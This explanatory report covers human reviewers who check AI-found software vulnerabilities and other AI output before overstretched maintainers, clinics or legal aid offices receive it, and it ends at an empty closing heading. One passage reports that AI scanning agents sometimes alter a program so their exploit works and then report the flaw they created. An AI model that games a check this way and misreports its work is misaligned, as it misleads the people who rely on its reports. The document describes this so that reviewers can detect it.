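# Trusted human intermediaries between high-volume AI systems and under-resourced institutions

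## What these intermediaries do and whom they serve

A trusted human intermediary is a person or team that handles an AI system's output before an institution has to act on it. The job exists because AI systems now produce bug reports, medical notes, legal documents and abuse tips faster than many institutions can read them. The producer is the AI system together with the organisation that runs it. The intermediary takes the producer's output and passes some of it to the recipient, the institution that must act, such as a volunteer software project, a clinic, a legal aid office or a police unit. The recipient serves members of the public, such as the patient described in a medical note or the tenant with a court date. These people have the most at stake and usually never hear of the intermediary.

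Software security has developed this chain most fully. When someone finds a security flaw, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's makers privately and giving them time to fix the flaw before it is published. *Understanding CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists a finder, a reporter, a vendor who makes the software, a deployer who installs the fix, and a coordinator who helps the others work together. The guide assigns the job of validating a report to both the vendor and the coordinator, so the vendor usually still has to check what the coordinator has validated, but it receives fewer and better reports. The guide also notes that one organisation often plays several roles. The same is true outside software, where an intermediary may work for the producer, the recipient or neither.

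### The five tasks

The work comes down to filtering, verifying, adding context, pacing delivery and following up.

Intermediaries start with candidate findings, which an AI system has flagged but no person has checked. They filter out items the recipient should never have to see, such as duplicates and those outside its remit. They also verify that an item is real, by reproducing a crash or checking a draft note against the recording. People in the field often call much of this work "triage", which means sorting items by whether they are real, how serious they are and who should deal with them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

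Context is the information the recipient needs to judge the item in its own setting. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other cloud software, gives the example of a reported flaw that an attacker could use only after gaining full administrator rights. Such an attacker can already do everything the flaw would allow, so there is nothing to fix. Pacing keeps deliveries within the recipient's absorption capacity, which is the number of items it can act on in a given time. Following up covers everything after the handover, including answering questions, testing the fix, and trying another route when nobody replies.

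A producer can commit to these duties itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in its policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that a human researcher will generally have reviewed and confirmed the reports it sends, and that they will include a suggested fix where one exists. It also promises to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending one project a large volume of findings. If a project has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator. The policy's timelines apply only to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how the 15-day step works in practice.

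Follow-up is probably the easiest of the five to drop. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* describes cases that last longer than the finder has time for, and suggests using a coordinator to take on some of the work. CERT/CC adds that coordinators also have limited capacity and must choose which cases to take. It also reports that many vendors appreciate a report even when the reporter disappears right after sending it, which suggests that a good handover can replace some of the follow-up.

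### Who already does this work

Disclosure coordinators pass information about a security flaw between the people who found it and the people who must fix it. They are most useful when a flaw affects many vendors, or when the finder and a vendor cannot agree on whether it is a flaw.

Their trade goes back to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that crippled much of the early internet in November 1988. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* recounts that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, about three miles away. FIRST, the association that response teams later formed, recalls that the reaction was uncoordinated, with duplicated effort and conflicting solutions. Within two weeks Carnegie Mellon had a Computer Emergency Response Team. DARPA (1988), the US military research agency behind the team, argued in its December announcement that computer systems had become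 too varied for any single organisation to keep all the necessary expertise in-house. The team eventually had fast, secure channels into about 800 software organisations. William Scherlis, who helped lead the response to the worm, told Communications of the ACM that he was glad to see many such teams appear, because nobody would have trusted a single team enough.

Clinical scribes write up medical visits for doctors. In *The future of medical scribes documenting in the electronic health record*, Corby, Whittaker and colleagues (2021) trace the job to nurses who took it on in 1975 and cite an estimate of nearly 100,000 scribes in the United States. An AI scribe is software that listens to the visit and drafts the note, but someone still has to check the draft. In the workflow that *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes, the clinician reviews, edits and finalises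 it.

Medical transcriptionists, who used to type up doctors' dictation, went through this change years earlier. Now speech recognition software most commonly prepares a first draft, and the transcriptionist corrects it against the recording before returning it for approval, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes and counted 7.4 errors per 100 words in the software's draft, 0.4 after the transcriptionist's corrections and 0.3 after the physician signed. After the transcriptionist's corrections, 32 of the notes still had at least one error that could affect a patient's care. There were still about 42,000 medical transcriptionist jobs in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a slow decline, partly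 because better software lets fewer people check more notes.

Legal aid offices give free help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, but have to ration it. Their triage staff take the first call, work out what kind of legal problem the caller has and how close the deadline is, and decide who needs a lawyer. Other callers may go to a navigator, a trained helper who guides people through a legal or benefits process and is usually not a lawyer.

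A reporting clearinghouse is a central body that receives reports from many sources and passes them to the right authority. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children does this for online platforms' reports of child sexual abuse, many of which begin when software flags an image.

### What makes a recipient fragile

Unlike a bank, most recipients in this field cannot hire more people when they receive too many reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) names 28 software projects under strain, including the Linux kernel, and describes them all as short of people and money. Maintainers, the people who look after such projects, often do so in their spare time. Daniel Stenberg himself leads curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, so he has a stake in the problem he describes.

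New contributors take up maintainers' time before they save any. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. More maintainers said that new contributors need extra mentoring than said they need less, and the mentoring falls to the people already working through the queue. Even on projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that close to a third of incoming code changes were low quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. These estimates are from memory and combine bad work with machine-written work, which may be perfectly good, but a person has to read each change to find out which it is.

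This obligation to read everything causes much of the trouble. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that open-source maintainers may ignore ordinary requests, since they don't owe anyone a free feature, but were expected to answer security reports. The reporter brought scarce insight and kept it confidential, and in return the project owed a prompt answer and credit. Filippo Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, now thinks this arrangement is lapsing because maintainers and attackers can both get similar insight from a language model. Clinics and police units still have to read what they receive, because somebody must answer for what the patient's record says, and a police unit that leaves an abuse tip unread may be leaving a child in danger.

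Intermediaries can also do harm both by missing errors and by raising false alarms. One drafting error that Zhou and colleagues recorded changed Rapamune, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, to verapamil, a heart drug. False alarms waste hours and, less obviously, lead recipients with no time to spare to work on reducing the number of reports. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security firm SRLabs, describes a proposed change to OpenSC, a widely used smart-card library, to replace a function that kept attracting automated complaints. One observer read the change as an attempt to stop the reports, with little real gain in security.

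### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* compares the cost of running an AI scan with the cost of sorting its findings. The company ran a simple AI scan over 1.8 million lines of business software. It took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Sorting them would cost about $128,000, assuming half an hour per finding and $72 an hour for an engineer. That is some 400 times the price of the scan, and it doesn't include fixing anything.

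The half-hour per finding is an assumption by Contrast Security, which sells a rival approach and concedes that many of the findings are not worth reviewing. Even at five minutes per finding, though, the bill would be around $21,000, so the imbalance would remain. Half an hour also looks low for security reports to open-source projects, since both CNCF and Stenberg say each one takes hours to days.

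Better AI output does not necessarily save the recipient time. Zorz recounts that Stenberg described curl in 2025 as overwhelmed by worthless AI reports, but said by April 2026 that those had stopped and that really good ones were arriving in growing numbers. In his October slides, Stenberg says that higher-quality reports take longer to assess, though the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem. Worthless reports are quick to dismiss, but a polished report of a real bug can take an afternoon to assess if it is wrong about whether the bug endangers anyone.

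A producer may be able to reduce the recipient's costs by spending more on the scan itself. Contrast Security tried a more careful scan with several specialised agents and estimated from a partial run that the computing alone would cost between $43,000 and $107,000. Sorting the results became much cheaper, but the total barely changed, at $65,000 to $150,000. A company scanning its own code would therefore save little, but a volunteer project receiving the results would be greatly relieved because someone else would pay for the computing.

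Machine checking was of limited help in the same company's tests. A panel of three AI models confirmed 14.9% of the findings and set 57% aside for further analysis, but engineers who reviewed the results still found half of the remaining findings to be false. These figures will soon be out of date as models improve. However, producers report the same bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) calls human review the rate-limiting step in its own programme, where outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026.

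An intermediary takes the work of checking away from the party least able to do it. This works only if the recipient can rely on the result, because a recipient that must redo every check saves no time. Valsorda argues that outsiders can help with triage only if the recipient already trusts them, since strangers' reports contain about as much noise as a model's raw output.

### An invented example

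In an example with invented figures, an AI system produces 1,000 items, of which 50 are real. An intermediary checks them all and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

| | Passed on | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| False | 47 | 903 | 950 |
| Total | 92 | 908 | 1,000 |

The intermediary checks 1,000 items and judges 92 of them (9%) real. The recipient then checks only those 92, which takes 46 hours instead of 500 at 30 minutes an item, and judges 45 of them (49%) real. These percentages are true positive shares, the fraction of checked items judged real, and they depend on who judges and how they define a true positive. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive when an outside firm confirms it, even if it duplicates a known bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer might well not count findings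 of either kind.

The five real items in the "stopped" column are misses, important items that the intermediary dropped or failed to notice. Losing one real item in ten would be a large loss for a recipient that could have read all 1,000 items itself. But a recipient with only 46 hours, working alone, would have opened 92 items more or less at random and found four or five real ones, compared with the 45 it finds with the intermediary.

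The intermediary takes on work that the recipient would otherwise do. If it also needs half an hour per item, checking 1,000 items takes it 500 hours, and the two parties together spend more time than the recipient would have spent alone. The arrangement helps when the intermediary is faster or has time that the recipient lacks. If items arrive faster than the intermediary can check them, the backlog builds up there instead of at the recipient.

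The result also depends heavily on the share of incoming items that are real. If the producer sends 10,000 items with the same 50 real ones among them, an equally careful intermediary passes on about 542, of which 8% are real, and the recipient is back to 271 hours of work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, would let even more false items through.

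A high true positive share doesn't prove that an intermediary is doing good work. An intermediary that passed on only the 20 most obvious real items and one false one would score 95% but miss the other 30 real items. The recipient would be satisfied because it never sees what the intermediary stopped. Finding the missed items requires rechecking the stopped pile, where about one item in 180 is real in the original example. At half an hour per item, a second reader would spend about 90 hours to find each one.

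## Checking AI-found security flaws before they reach maintainers

The half hour per item in that example covers several tasks. In software security, whoever checks a possible flaw has to reproduce it, decide whether it is a bug and whether an attacker could use it, rate its severity, look for duplicates and write the report.

Two international standards describe the recipient's side of this work. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) gives software vendors guidelines on receiving reports of possible flaws and publishing information about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers the steps in between, processing the reports and fixing the flaws. BSI's *Cybersecurity multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* lists the stages as preparation, receipt, verification, developing a fix, release and post-release. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote both standards, argues in Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability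 Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) that most organisations have neglected the processes in 30111 for decades. ISO/IEC has listed 30111 for revision since September 2025.

An intermediary effectively does the verification stage before the report reaches the maintainer. Both standards address vendors, so companies that find flaws in other people's software have had to write their own rules for checking their reports.

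### One finding, step by step

Suppose a photo viewer copies the caption stored in an image file into a 64-byte space in memory, and an AI system reports that the program never checks the caption's length. A caption longer than 64 bytes would overwrite whatever lies next to that space, and attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to run their own commands.

To reproduce the flaw, the reviewer opens a file with a 200-byte caption. If the program crashes, a memory-checking tool can usually show which line wrote past the end of the space set aside for the caption. Security people call a working demonstration like this a proof of concept. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) treats a suspected flaw as noise until someone confirms it by running the code. Its author has some standing on the subject, having committed the 1998 OpenBSD operating system code in which Anthropic's model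 found a now famous flaw 27 years later.

A demonstration can still mislead. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses AI agents to scan its own code. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edit a program so that their exploit works, then report the flaw they just created. Cloudflare therefore runs every proof of concept against the original code. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, adds that a malformed input may crash an unrelated background process, which the agent then mistakes for success. The reviewer of the photo viewer should therefore check that the crash happens in the code that copies the caption.

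A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the agent may have built the attack badly. Czarniak nevertheless recommends automatically discarding any finding whose test fails, to spare the engineers. This is sensible for a team with too many findings, but it will discard some real flaws. The rule also suits some flaws better than others. A memory overflow usually causes a crash, but a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices does not, and a tester can recognise it only by knowing who is supposed to see what. For such cases, SRLabs accepts a reasoned account of how untrusted input reaches a sensitive action instead of a test that demonstrates the flaw.

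Once the reviewer has seen the behaviour, they must decide whether it is a bug by comparing it with what the program was meant to do. A crash on a long caption is plainly a bug in a photo viewer, but it might not be one in a software library whose documentation tells programmers to check the length themselves. Cloudflare has seen agents write tests that prove only that a command meant to run programs does so. Written guidance from the project helps a lot. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the security documentation of pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, was dramatically effective at cutting false positives.

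A real bug may still be useless to an attacker. To judge whether it is, the reviewer needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can already do and what more the flaw would let them do. An outsider can reach the caption flaw because anyone can email a photo, but no outsider could reach it if the program only read captions from its own built-in icons. Czarniak says that AI agents often produce working attacks on real flaws that do not matter, such as flaws in code the program never runs. Cloudflare requires its agent to name the attacker and the boundary crossed before reporting a flaw. A second AI model then checks the company's configuration records to see whether the code is exposed in practice. The reviewer of an open-source library has no such records, because other people have built the library into programs the reviewer has never seen.

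Severity depends on what an attacker gains and how easily. The photo flaw would rate higher if it let an attacker take over the computer than if it only crashed the viewer. It would rate somewhat lower because the victim has to open the file. Projects weigh these factors differently, so no test can settle the rating. The usual error is to rate a flaw too high. Trail of Bits finds that models rate everything as critical unless they are given explicit guidance. SRLabs would leave severity entirely to people. Anthropic says it will generally defer to the maintainer when the two disagree about a rating.

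The next step is to search for duplicates. Suppose a second candidate is a crash that occurs when the photo viewer prints a caption. The file and the crash are different, but if the same missing length check causes both crashes, one fix resolves both and the maintainer needs only one report. Trail of Bits calls this the easiest part of triage to automate, while Cloudflare found it hard enough to need dedicated AI agents.

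Trail of Bits and Cloudflare are probably describing different jobs. Trail of Bits means comparing a new report with one project's open issues. Cloudflare was sorting 13,841 findings from 145 code repositories, and comparing every pair would take almost 96 million comparisons. Instead, it uses ordinary code to shortlist findings that share files or functions, and only then asks a model whether a single fix would resolve several of them. This removed 5,442 duplicates, or 39% of the findings.

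The reviewer also has to check whether the project has already fixed the flaw, and check again if the finding has been waiting. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) identified 18 flaws listed in Anthropic's public records that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates can also help an intermediary assess the recipient. Luta Security sees more of them in less mature software and in organisations slow to produce or apply patches.

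The report then includes the evidence the maintainer needs to repeat the check. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) calls for a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and reproduction steps or a proof of concept where possible. OpenAI also adds a packaged test environment where feasible. For the photo viewer, the most useful item would be the image file with the long caption.

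### Anthropic's figures for November 2026

Anthropic publishes the fullest record of this process. Its Claude models search open-source projects for flaws, and six outside security firms reproduce the findings, re-rate them and write up the real ones. Anthropic published these totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
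| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that an outside firm has examined |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | Findings that the firm confirmed as real (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Reports sent to maintainers after a firm's check |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Reports that Anthropic sent without that check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which the maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the project has since released a fix |

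"Valid" follows Anthropic's broad definition of a true positive, which includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic uses this definition because it relies on the firms' verdicts and learns what a maintainer thinks only after sending the report. It acknowledges that firms sometimes approve invalid findings and reject valid ones. Garrity notes that curl's maintainer, by contrast, accepted only one of five findings as a vulnerability.

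The 94.2% also applies only to the candidates that the firms examined, about one in six. Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look critical or high in severity, so these are not a random sample, and the percentage could be higher or lower among the unexamined candidates. Fewer than a third of the 6,009 valid findings had gone to maintainers by the reviewed route. Anthropic attributes part of the gap to limited capacity, and some of the rest will be duplicates that don't need to be reported again.

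Claude's severity ratings matched the firms' exactly in 88% of the 1,868 findings that Anthropic compared. Most of the disagreement was over findings that Claude rated "critical". The firms kept only 170 of those 302 ratings, compared with 1,079 of its 1,128 "high" ratings. But the comparison covers only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what it has reported or plans to report, so it may leave out findings that a firm judged trivial.

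An earlier count in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and reviewers had assessed. Reviewers judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical. Garrity compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because projects apply their own severity rules, which Claude does not see. Whatever the reason, if nine in ten reports arrive marked high or critical, the rating doesn't help maintainers decide which to open first.

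### Reports that skip the outside check

The direct reports make up 63% of everything Anthropic has reported. In May, Anthropic said it sometimes reported directly when maintainers asked it to. By November, it listed such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it reports directly, and it warns that these reports may contain false positives.

The direct reports appear to conflict with Anthropic's policy that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed what it sends, unless Anthropic's own staff check them. That is possible, since the company says only that they lack "the same independent check". But it gives no true positive share for these reports. Even if the 94.2% applied to them, about 190 of the 3,225 would be false alarms, and a maintainer may need hours or days to dismiss each one. Maintainers who have asked for raw findings have accepted that extra work, perhaps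 because they would rather hear early than wait for a firm to become available, but other maintainers have not.

Anthropic's figures give some evidence of what can go wrong on this route. Its totals for all reports, acknowledged reports and direct reports fell between its October and November updates. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings, and some because it had withdrawn them. Some maintainers had presumably received the same flaw more than once from the same sender, and the drop in acknowledged reports suggests that they had spent time replying.

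Other totals fell, but the number of reports sent after outside review did not. One would expect this if the firms were catching duplicates, although new reports during October could have hidden a correction. Either way, Anthropic failed to catch duplicates when it had all the information it needed. A maintainer might be excused for not recognising two differently worded reports as one flaw, but Anthropic had both reports before it sent the second.

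### Why patches are a better measure

Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of valid findings. A patch means that a maintainer, who knows the code and gains nothing from a high count, thought the flaw worth fixing. The firms, which Anthropic has engaged to check the findings, give their verdicts earlier.

Patches are slow to appear, though, because somebody has to write, test and release each fix. In May, Anthropic put the average for a high or critical flaw at two weeks. The 629 patches amount to about one in eight of the flaws reported so far. That share is better read as a minimum, because many of the other flaws may still be awaiting a patch. Projects also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for such fixes, probably misses a few.

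The patch count can also overstate what the reports achieved. A maintainer may change harmless code just to stop the complaints, as the observer of OpenSC suspected, and a fix protects nobody until people install it. SRLabs recounts that in February 2026 Joe Malcolm looked up three flaws that Anthropic had publicised as examples and found that the fixes for two did not seem to have reached a release. Someone deciding whether to fund an intermediary could reasonably ask for the number of valid reports in the first months and the number of patches after that, along with how many reports were old enough for a patch to be likely.

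### How Google and OpenAI check

Google's practice varies by team. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* reports that Big Sleep, a system from the company's DeepMind and Project Zero groups, found a first batch of 20 flaws in open-source software. In Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025), a Google spokesperson says that the AI agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that a human expert was involved before the flaws were reported. She does not specify whether the expert repeated the test or only read the results.

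Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes a system at Mandiant in which a consultant first approves the threat model. AI agents then propose possible flaws, and other agents try to confirm or disprove them. For each flaw that remains, a consultant carries out the attack, checks that no overlooked safeguard blocks it, and discards the finding if the attack fails. This takes more human time than reading a log, but it protects much better against an agent that has rigged its own test.

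Google automates more of the checking for its own cloud software. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Betz and Shah, 2026) reports that naive AI scanning gave true positive shares below 7%. Google now has further agents criticise the findings and remove duplicates, and it runs the proposed attack in an isolated test environment before alerting a developer. The 7% figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 94.2%, because it describes crude scans in general, while Anthropic's describes a selected set of findings from a strong model. A true positive share depends as much on which findings reached the reviewer as on the AI system that produced them.

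OpenAI's policy is the simplest. A security engineer reviews every report of a machine-found flaw for accuracy, reproducibility and quality before OpenAI sends it. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's practice, because it has no separate route for unreviewed reports. But the reviewer works for the company that wants to send the report, and OpenAI reserves the right to depart from the policy. It also expects its procedures to change substantially as security research becomes more automated.

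Trail of Bits engineers do the checking in Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI runs with the firm. They reproduce the evidence, compare it with the software project's own threat model, remove duplicates and reassess severity, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported and 466 fixes merged, or 23%, compared with Anthropic's 12%. The engineers write many of those fixes themselves, which probably explains much of the difference.

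OpenAI is also automating part of the check. It reports in *Codex Security now in research preview* that its scanning tool now overstates severity over 90% less often than at first, and that false positive rates have fallen by more than half. Without the starting rates, a maintainer cannot tell how many false alarms remain.

These checks mainly remove false alarms, and it is much harder to find out what they miss. Czarniak warns that a team preoccupied with noise can develop a false sense of security. Cloudflare declines to give a miss rate because nobody has a list of every real bug in a codebase, but it says that one run of its original scanning tool found only about half the bugs that several runs did. Mandiant avoids this problem by writing programs with known flaws. Its consultants confirm by hand that each flaw is exploitable, then count how many the AI agents find. This measures what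 the agents overlook, but not how often a consultant rejects a real finding because the attack happened to fail.

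## Delivering findings in a form and at a pace maintainers can use

Confirming a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a maintainer has understood the report, chosen a fix and released it. A good intermediary can shorten that work considerably, but even correct reports can overwhelm a maintainer if the intermediary is careless about how they are delivered.

### Learning how the project sees its risks

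curl's team has handled well over a thousand vulnerability reports, and Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) is the closest thing to a recipient's specification. It tells reporters to begin with the project's documentation, because behaviour that the documentation already describes is probably not a vulnerability. Of the four findings from Anthropic's Mythos model that the team rejected in May 2026, Stenberg recounts, three were shortcomings that the documentation already mentioned and one was an ordinary bug. An intermediary who had read the documentation could have removed those three before the team spent hours on the list.

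CNCF advises people who run scanners to give the tools the project's latest threat model and its rules for filing bugs. Maintainers revise a threat model as they rule out classes of report, so last month's copy may be out of date. Someone who thinks the threat model is wrong should start a discussion instead of filing a report that it excludes. Trail of Bits got its most consistent results from projects with a file, usually called AGENTS.md, that lists the documents AI models should consult.

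Many projects have never written down a threat model. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, suggest that one can be as simple as answers to four questions: what the project is building, how someone could break it, what the project will do about that, and how well it did. Written answers also give maintainers something to cite when they decline a report. An intermediary planning to send more than a handful of findings could reasonably offer to draft the threat model.

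Maintainers have some context that outsiders lack. Outsiders can search a project's public issues but not its private security reports, so only maintainers know whether other people have already reported the same flaw. Maintainers also know which parts of the code past audits have covered and which parts nobody has looked at for years.

### What a usable report contains

Stenberg wants a report's first paragraph to be short and written by a person, explaining the problem and the harm it leads to. For the photo viewer with the unchecked caption, it might read: "The viewer copies an image's caption into a 64-byte space without checking its length. Anyone who can send a user a photo can crash the viewer, and may be able to run commands on the user's computer." In his view, a reporter who cannot write this paragraph does not yet understand the flaw and needs to study it further. He also complains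 about enormous reports that explain every detail three times.

The report also needs a reproducer, ideally a self-contained script that the maintainer can run to see the flaw occur. Developers use it first to understand the problem and then as the basis of a test for the fix. If the reporter leaves it out, the maintainers have to write it. CNCF has seen reproducers that do not compile, and others that attack a lookalike program written by the AI model instead of the project's own code. A model that resorts to a lookalike has probably found nothing that works on the real code. Aniszczyk and colleagues add that reporters should send reproducers privately, because attackers can use them too.

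Maintainers need to know which version the reporter tested, preferably the latest, and the earliest version with the flaw. The earliest version goes into the public advisory that tells users whether they are affected. A reporter can find it by testing a version halfway back through the project's history, then repeatedly halving the remaining range until they find the change that introduced the flaw.

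Reporters omit a proposed patch more often than any other part of a report. Stenberg says in his October slides that reports rarely contain fixes, while Aniszczyk and colleagues insist that "fixes are more important than findings" and estimate that a first draft can save hours. Stenberg would be glad of even a draft that gets 80% of the way, partly because it helps the team understand the flaw. CNCF warns that the final fix may look nothing like the draft, since maintainers know the code better. Anthropic labels its candidate patches by origin, which should help maintainers judge how closely to read them.

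These sources disagree about whether reports should mention AI. Stenberg says that how somebody found a flaw matters little to the security team. Aniszczyk and colleagues want reporters to be open about using AI, and Anthropic labels its AI-found reports. Maintainers can infer from the label that other people with similar tools may soon find the same flaw, but not whether the report is correct.

A report from September 2026 shows how well a finding can be delivered. Luna Tong of Anthropic sent curl a flaw in its code for uploading files, along with a packaged environment that reproduced it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg calls the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time and urges his readers to look at the report and reproducer, which he describes as awesome.

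### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, goes further than most programmes because the intermediary also writes fixes. Maintainers apply, and each selected project gets a Trail of Bits engineer for a full week. The engineer and maintainers first discuss what the project needs, which OpenAI says might be validating suspected flaws, writing patches or improving the project's automated checks. The engineer then uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws, checks the results and submits patches in the way the project prefers. Maintainers decide which patches to use and how to disclose the flaws.

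In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 code changes, of which maintainers had merged 37 when the firm published its account. Those numbers leave out most of what it reported privately. Some of the counted work had little to do with vulnerabilities, such as a clearer confirmation message for administrators of PyPI, the Python package index. Trail of Bits says its best contributions were arguably not bug fixes.

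Maintainers do not always need someone else to write the patch. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. They evidently had the time that day, and a clear report was enough.

The programme has since grown to 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues, according to the latest figures on Trail of Bits' public tracker. The engineers have written patches for 679 of the issues. Maintainers have accepted 472 of these patches, and the other 207 are still open. Because these two groups account for every patch, either maintainers have never rejected one or the tracker omits rejected patches, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from it.

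The other 1,376 issues, two thirds of the total and about 19 per codebase, had no patch. Writing fixes is evidently slow even for a specialist firm with the newest models, and a project may end its week with more known problems than it had before. The programme quotes one maintainer who is delighted with the findings but expects to take a while to get through them.

Patch the Planet chose which testimonials to publish, and all of them are favourable, but their details are still useful. One maintainer says the patches needed only minor tweaks, and that other AI-generated reports are usually right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model.

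### Agreeing a pace

Stenberg considers it polite for a reporter with several findings to ask how the team would like to receive the rest. The team might prefer separate reports, a single curated list or a slow trickle. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that reviewing one report takes one to eight hours. A volunteer with five hours a week for security work would therefore need four to 32 weeks to review a batch of 20 reports, before fixing anything.

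An intermediary should also keep no more reports open than it has time to follow up. Stenberg describes the first submission as the start of an exchange that can last for months, in which the reporter answers questions, helps settle the severity, improves the patch and checks the wording of the advisory. CNCF tells reporters that a flaw they would not personally follow up is probably not worth the maintainer's time either.

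Anthropic's promise to seek agreement on a pace covers only its own reports. If three companies each keep to an agreed five reports a week, the maintainer still gets 15, many of which may be duplicates.

Two industry groups are trying to coordinate across senders. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of two dozen companies led by the software firm Chainguard. Athena plans to remove duplicates and deliver findings in batches. By June it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects. It also intends to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before the flaws become public, which could protect their users while the original maintainers catch up. The Linux Foundation's Akrites offers a shared response team and a standard disclosure process. Poireault's *Linux Foundation's Akrites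 to Go Live in September* (2026) reported that it was due to start accepting AI-powered reports that month.

### Anthropic's deadlines from January 2027

Someone who reports a flaw privately usually sets a date for publishing the details, whether or not a fix exists by then. The date gives the vendor a reason to act and gives users a chance to protect themselves if the vendor doesn't. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that Anthropic is bringing that date forward.

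| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will negotiate separately over flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or a shared internet standard. It may also adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

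Anthropic is holding critical and high-severity reports that have passed its old 90-day deadline, and is giving maintainers another 30 days before it publishes them. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws remained unfixed past a limit three times as long as the new one. The backlog suggests that 30 days will often be too short and that Anthropic has been reluctant to publish on time. Maintainers may wonder how strictly it will apply the new deadline.

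The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as results from OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects that sign up (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Zorz notes that Anthropic has not said which deadline such findings follow. The gap could be large because the outside firms had not checked most of the reports Anthropic had sent by November, though Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of them.

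Severity ratings matter more under the new policy because they decide the deadline. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to medium gets 15 more days. Maintainers have rated far fewer of Claude's findings as high or critical than Claude has, so they will often lower ratings, usually in good faith.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, does not base its deadlines on a flaw's severity. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero now gives every vendor 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. It has also stopped negotiating over whether a vendor has fixed a bug, because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Except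 for flaws that are under attack, it publishes on the set day unless the vendor asks for an earlier date or the details are already public. It has made only five exceptions in 12 years, according to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

### When nobody replies

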